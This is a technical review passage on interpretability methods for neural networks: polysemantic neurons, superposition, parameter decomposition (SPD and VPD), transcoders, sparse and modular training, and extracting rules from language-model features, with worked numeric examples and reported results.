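The three-step method puts each neuron in one group, which assumes that the neuron responds to one kind of thing. Even a tiny network can break this assumption. Suppose a single hidden neuron replaces all four in the example network:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − 1),

with a score of h − 0.5. The new network gives the same class as the old one on all eight inputs. But h is polysemantic. Its activation is 1 for the input 1, 1, 0, because x1 and x2 are both on, and also 1 for 0, 0, 1, because x3 is on.

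Grouping can't separate the two functions because there is only one neuron to group. The surrogate tree splits on whether h is active and always matches the network, but it does not contain the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3".

According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), most neurons in ordinary language models seem to perform many distinct functions, and each neuron connects to thousands of others.

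### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a quotation is still open. In superposition, a network has more features than neurons, representing each feature with a combination of neurons instead of a single dedicated neuron.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and each feature switches on a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. The next layer can detect the feature that uses A and B with ReLU(A + B − 1), the same formula as h1. The result is 1 if both neurons are on and 0 if only one is. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the feature for A and C coincides with the feature for B and D, all four neurons are on, and the detector for A and B outputs 1 even though its feature is absent.

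Each neuron now takes part in three features. If exactly one feature is present at a time and all six are equally common, the correlation between any two neurons is −1/3. The correlations therefore give a clustering algorithm no basis for grouping A with B rather than with C or D, and any of these groups would fit only one of A's three functions. The probability model doesn't help either, because it also allows each neuron only one group.

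The compression can go much further. A theoretical example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons, provided only one circuit is active at a time. Saha and colleagues could separate a network's functions better with weighted combinations of neurons than with sets of neurons, which also suggests that the neuron is often the wrong unit.

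### Splitting the weights instead of sorting the neurons

One remedy is to split the neuron's weights into a piece for each function. The neuron h has the weights (1, 1, 2), which are the sum of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The first piece handles "x1 and x2" and the second handles x3.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give a method for finding such pieces. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of parameter subcomponents,

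W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where U_c and V_c are vectors and the product of the two is a rank-one matrix. A subcomponent can do only one simple thing. It computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations, with the weights in V_c, and adds the result to the next layer's neurons in the fixed proportions given by U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, just as h has two pieces, so the method can find circuits in superposition. The biases stay whole.

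The weights (1, 1, 2) are also the sum of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the method needs a way to choose between splits. It uses causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay intact. To test these ratings, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

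m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with an importance of 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 up. The network with masked weights has to give nearly the same output as the original.

The table applies this test to the two pieces of h. It uses only the output's class and marks each piece as needed or not needed.

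| Inputs | (1, 1, 0) adds | (0, 0, 2) adds | Piece needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 100, 010 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| 001 | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| 101, 011 | 1 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | Either one |

Over the eight inputs, the network needs a piece five times. With the other split, into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the count is seven, because the network needs both pieces on the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. A lower count is better, so the method selects the split that matches the two functions. The last row, for the input 1, 1, 1, also shows that the choice of important pieces isn't always unique. One can remove either piece without changing the class, but not both, so one of them has to count as important, and the class doesn't determine which.

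In a larger network nobody can work out the importances by hand, so a small additional network learns to predict them while the subcomponents are trained. The training penalises differences between W and the sum of its subcomponents, changes in the output when masks are applied, and high importances. Without the last penalty, the additional network could assign full importance to every subcomponent, and the masks would never remove anything.

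An earlier method from the same line of research gave every component a full set of weights, so each one took up as much memory as the network. Rank-one components need far less memory. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that the earlier method couldn't handle in practice. They did not apply the method to a full language model.

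### Choosing the most damaging masks

In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and six colleagues published a stricter version called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Random sampling rarely finds the most harmful masks, so VPD also searches for them by adjusting masks step by step, within the range the importances allow, to change the network's output as much as possible. It then trains the decomposition to preserve the output under both these masks and random ones.

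Bushnaq and colleagues use a fake decomposition to explain why the masks should be able to leave some unimportant pieces switched on. For each training example, it contains an invented piece of weights that gives the right output by itself and is rated important only on that example. One more piece makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition is just a list of memorised answers, but it would pass perfectly if the only test were to remove every unimportant piece at once. It fails once the masks can leave some of those pieces on, because they interfere with the answer.

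The same rule handles pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both count as important.

VPD has four aims for its components:

- **Parameter-faithful:** together they add up to the original weights. For each weight matrix, VPD stores whatever the subcomponents leave over. Training keeps this remainder small, and it never counts as important.
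- **Minimal:** as few as possible are important on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** any set that includes the important ones gives nearly the same output as the whole network.
- **Simple:** each one does as little as possible.

Rank-one pieces aren't always simple enough. The weights (1, 1, 2) already form a rank-one matrix, and leaving them whole also gives a count of five, so minimality doesn't favour splitting them. VPD adds a penalty proportional to n × log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of inputs on which a piece is needed, so the penalty rises faster than n. This favours the split, because the penalty is 5 × log₂ 6 = 12.9 for the undivided weights of h but 3 × log₂ 4 + 2 × log₂ 3 = 9.2 for the two pieces, if (1, 1, 0) counts as the important one on 1, 1, 1.

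### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2 per cent) were important at any one position in a text.

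The table shows how well the model predicts the next token with different parts of the decomposition in place. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
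| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together perform almost as well as the original model. Using only the important ones raises the loss by 0.23, so the correct token typically gets about four-fifths of the probability it had before. This reduced model performs only as well as the original did after an eighth of its training, because the last stretch of training improves a model slowly.

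The decomposition withstands a short search for damaging masks but not a long one. After 20 search steps, the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but have not settled on how much is enough. They do not want complete robustness, because a long enough search can add up faint noise from circuits that play no real part in the answer.

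The method also involves much computation that the reader never sees. The network that predicts the importances has eight layers and, judging by its published dimensions, about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. TreeView's random forests have a similar problem.

### Comparison with learned features

The more common way to deal with superposition is to look for features in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to produce a feedforward block's output from the block's input.

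Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward blocks of their model with transcoders and compared the result with VPD. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. But the comparison gives VPD an advantage, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to copy each block separately.

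They therefore trained other transcoders on the final predictions too. Some learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that earlier transcoders had altered. When tested under their training conditions, the best transcoders beat VPD. With 16 active features per block, one version raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received altered ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. For a method meant to find the network's own mechanisms, this stability matters more than the best single score, because a transcoder that copied each block's computation accurately wouldn't depend so heavily on the test conditions.

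Transcoders also suffer from feature splitting, in which a larger list of features divides one general feature into several narrow ones. When the researchers made the transcoders' lists eight times longer, from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57 per cent of the features in one type of transcoder had more than one match in the longer list. When they gave VPD eight times as many subcomponents, only 2.7 per cent had more than one match, and the number of subcomponents VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

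The researchers compared how understandable the parts are by giving a language model several passages on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, then asking the model to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as the ordinary transcoders and better than the transcoders trained on the final predictions, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD is less consistent between runs than ordinary transcoders for single blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but low in absolute terms. The two vectors that make up a subcomponent matched better, at 0.48 and 0.52, while the transcoders reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that many decompositions may be equally valid. This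 is possible, but the low similarity is still a reason not to treat one run's subcomponents as the definitive parts of the network.

### Following a prediction and changing one

Subcomponents can explain, for example, how the model closes brackets. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Two subcomponents in the last two feedforward blocks help to select this bracket. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it still detects that something is open but no longer identifies what. The attention heads of earlier layers supply the information about the opening bracket.

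The size of the explanation depends on the masks. With importances alone as masks, 14 subcomponents are enough to reproduce the prediction, but this set fails completely when the masks are adversarial. An explanation that works under adversarial masks is much larger, with 162 subcomponents for the same prediction one step earlier, after "u". The small set also misrepresents what matters. Removing the outputs of the second layer's attention heads at the last token lowers the original model's probability for ">" to 0.015, but the same removal in an explanation tested only with the importances as masks leaves the probability near 1.

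Bushnaq and colleagues then edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its output vector with one that strongly favours the letter "o", so the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had to rely on the model's distinction between colons in emoticons and other colons, because replacing every prediction after a colon would have damaged ordinary text.

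For comparison, the researchers trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. Training on only 10 examples caused fewer side effects than the manual edit in the text around the emoticons, but more in other text. Training on 947 examples caused fewer in both. The researchers say they deliberately picked an easy case. The edit shows that they correctly identified what one subcomponent does, and it is stronger evidence of this than a plausible description would be. It does not show that most subcomponents are this easy to use.

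### Grouping the subcomponents

A mechanism may span several weight matrices, but each subcomponent belongs to only one, so VPD needs a step to group subcomponents. The 2025 method didn't include this step because the right groups were already known in its toy networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that are important at the same time. They choose the groups that allow the shortest description of what the model uses across a whole data set. The cost of a grouping is

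cost = Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions in the text at which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as important wherever at least one of its members is. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to pick out one group among k, and α sets the price of each subcomponent that a reader has to examine.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, α is 10, and two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions. Kept apart, they cost 200 × (13.3 + 10), or about 4,660. If they share 90 of those positions, a merged group is important at 110 positions and costs 110 × (13.3 + 20), or about 3,660, so merging pays. If they share only 50, the merged group costs about 4,990 and it is better to leave them apart. (This ignores a small saving on the other groups, which become slightly cheaper to name when there are fewer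 of them.)

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, as Ward's method does with neurons. It usually picks one of the merges that give the lowest values of the objective, but not always the very lowest, which helps it avoid getting stuck in a poor grouping. After everything has merged into one group, it goes back to the point where further merges stopped lowering the objective. One resulting group contains a subcomponent from the second layer and two from the third, all important on opening angle brackets.

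Grouping subcomponents of the weights instead of whole neurons solves the problem of polysemantic neurons in principle, because two groups can use the same neuron through different pieces of its weights. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues seldom needed the groups, since most subcomponents were understandable on their own. They also didn't tune α carefully. The method only groups subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, as many attention mechanisms do.

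VPD produces a set of interacting parts, not a decision tree. The researchers graph how strongly the parts influence one another on a given text, but such a graph doesn't give the rule that links a part to the ones before it, and nobody can calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. One could try using the parts' importances as labels for a tree, though neither paper does. In the network with the single neuron h, asking first whether (0, 0, 2) is important and then whether (1, 1, 0) is would bring back the two-question tree. But importance is defined by the effect on the answer, so a tree built this way would partly restate the answer it is supposed to explain.

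### Training a network that is easier to divide

The other remedy is to prevent the tangle from forming. Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing*, propose brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive. To the usual error, training adds the sum over all connections of

length × |weight|.

This L1 penalty is like the one Watanabe and colleagues used, but it is larger for connections between distant neurons, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other.

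Adjusting weights gradually can't move a neuron that starts in the wrong place, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the connection penalty. Suppose the original example network has its inputs at positions 1 to 3 and its hidden neurons at positions 1 to 4, in the order h1, h3, h2, h4. Counting only sideways distance, the penalty for the connections between the inputs and the hidden neurons is 10. Swapping h3 and h2 reduces it to 5 and leaves every activation the same.

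The resulting networks have parts that can be seen in a drawing of the connections. When a formula treats its input variables independently, the network sends them along separate paths. When a formula combines simpler ones, the network computes each simpler formula in its own region. Liu, Gan and Tegmark showed this on formulas, small classification problems and arithmetic. It is still unknown whether the method scales to large language models, and whether the parts it produces match the ones an expert would choose.

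OpenAI applied a more drastic restriction to language models similar to GPT-2. During training, it forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few dozen others. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do that task.

One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

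1. It records single and double quotes in separate channels, which are numbers that every layer can read and add to.
2. Two neurons in the first feedforward block turn this into one signal for "there is a quote" and another for which kind it is.
3. An attention operation in a later layer finds the opening quote, skips the text in between, and copies its kind to the current position.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

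The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without the circuit's few connections. This result is much closer than most in the field to the goal of the three-step method, because a person can read the whole mechanism and the researchers tested it by removing parts. For more complicated behaviour, such as tracking a variable's type, they could give only partial explanations.

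In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run. OpenAI's are far smaller than leading models, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained. We also can't use sparse training to explain a network that is already deployed. OpenAI mentions extracting sparse circuits from existing models as a possible next step.

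### Rebuilding a network as a tree of modules

Helm-Burger's forum post *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes dividing a large network into modules, each small enough for an expert to understand, and arranging the modules as a tree. Each fork sends an input to one branch or the other, so different modules specialise in different parts of the data. This tree would be the model itself, unlike a surrogate tree, and each module would still be a neural network.

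The proposal includes a rough calculation. It supposes that a very capable future model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Researchers had at that time managed to understand and rebuild a part of a network with about 5 × 10⁴ parameters, and Helm-Burger guesses that they might soon manage 5 × 10⁵. Dividing the model into modules of that size gives

3 × 10¹⁴ / (5 × 10⁵) = 6 × 10⁸ modules,

which is far too many to examine. Helm-Burger therefore aims for 5 × 10⁵ modules, with about 3 × 10¹¹ parameters in total. Some other technique would have to make the model a thousand times smaller without much loss of performance, and the post calls this plausible but gives no evidence for it. Even then, an expert who finished one module every working day would need about 2,000 years for all of them, and would still have to understand how they interact.

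A tree also grows quickly, since each level can have twice as many modules as the one above. Helm-Burger answers that modules further down handle narrower sets of data, so they could be smaller. According to the post, a strict tree may be too restrictive, and branches may need to share modules.

There are two suggested ways to build such a tree from an existing model. One is to replace the last layer with a neural-backed decision tree, which sorts classes by their output weights, but this leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The other is to copy the layers of GPT-2 into every branch of a tree with random forks, then train the forks. Because the branches start as copies, the tree should at first give nearly the same answers as GPT-2. After training, one could summarise the texts that reach each module as a list of typical words, and remove or retrain a branch that causes problems.

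The post gives no experimental evidence for any of this. Helm-Burger updated the code of an existing tree method and ran it successfully on some simple tabular data, but the steps for GPT-2 are only planned. Modular training and weight-sparse training have both produced working networks, though small ones.

### Fitting rules to a language model's features

If the neurons are polysemantic, the third step of the method could use learned features instead of groups of neurons as the decision tree's inputs. A limited search for recent work of this kind found methods that produce rules and scorecards, but none that produces a decision tree. *Tree SAE* (2026) and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) arrange the features of sparse autoencoders in hierarchies or graphs. These structures are closer to a merge tree than to a tree that predicts an answer.

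The nearest match is *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which explains language models that might be used to detect spam, judge the sentiment of a review or flag abusive text. It translates a model's internal activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which can be "yes" even when the word isn't in the text. In one negative review, "worse" and "amazing" are both "yes" although neither word appears.

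The method keeps the variables that differ most between the model's two answers. It then fits either a short rule made of "and", "or" and "not", or a scorecard that adds up points for each variable. The short rules use at most five conditions and would be easy to redraw as small decision trees.

Across six tasks with two possible answers each, a scorecard with one internal variable matched the model on 76.7 per cent of new texts, and a scorecard with 16 matched it on 88.8 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would have matched it on between 50 and 57 per cent. On the five tasks that allowed a comparison with words from the text, a scorecard with one internal variable matched the model 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for a scorecard with 32 words.

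But much of this fidelity comes from the task, as with Lal and Mithal's trees. When Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the points to the correct labels instead of the model's answers, fidelity was almost the same, at 88.7 per cent. On the 281 texts that the model got wrong, the original scorecards matched the model's answer in 66.2 per cent of cases and the refitted ones in 63.7 per cent, a difference of about seven texts. The refitted scorecards still depend on the model for their choice of variables, but the points themselves contain hardly any information about how the model differs from a correct classifier.

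A further experiment shows the difference between fidelity and faithfulness unusually clearly. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the variables from the text, so that the scorecards could run without the original classifier. The scorecards then matched the classifier on 91.1 per cent of texts, more often than they had with the real variables. When the small model also learned to imitate the classifier's answers, the figure rose to 93.3 per cent, although the model didn't predict the variables more accurately. The scorecards agreed with the classifier more often because errors in the predicted variables pushed them towards the classifier's answer.

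*Pando* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its tests, an AI agent has to state the rule behind another model's decisions, and the boundaries between those decisions have the shape of a tree. The agent was about as accurate with features from a sparse autoencoder as with sample decisions alone, and different ways of selecting the features changed the result by only about two percentage points.

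Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, start from interventions instead. In their arithmetic experiments, they look for single activations that, when replaced by an average, change whether a model's answer is correct. They then fit a rule that predicts which problems this happens for, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". To avoid testing every activation separately, they replace whole sets at once and search further only in sets that could still contain an influential activation.

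Replacing all the influential activations together made the models fail on at least 97.6 per cent of the arithmetic problems they had previously solved, so the search had found parts that matter. But of the 1,749 influential activations that Sovrano and colleagues found across six combinations of model and task, only 399, or 23 per cent, had a rule that predicted their effect well on new cases. One possible reason is that some activations are polysemantic, and an activation that matters in several unrelated ways may have no short rule.
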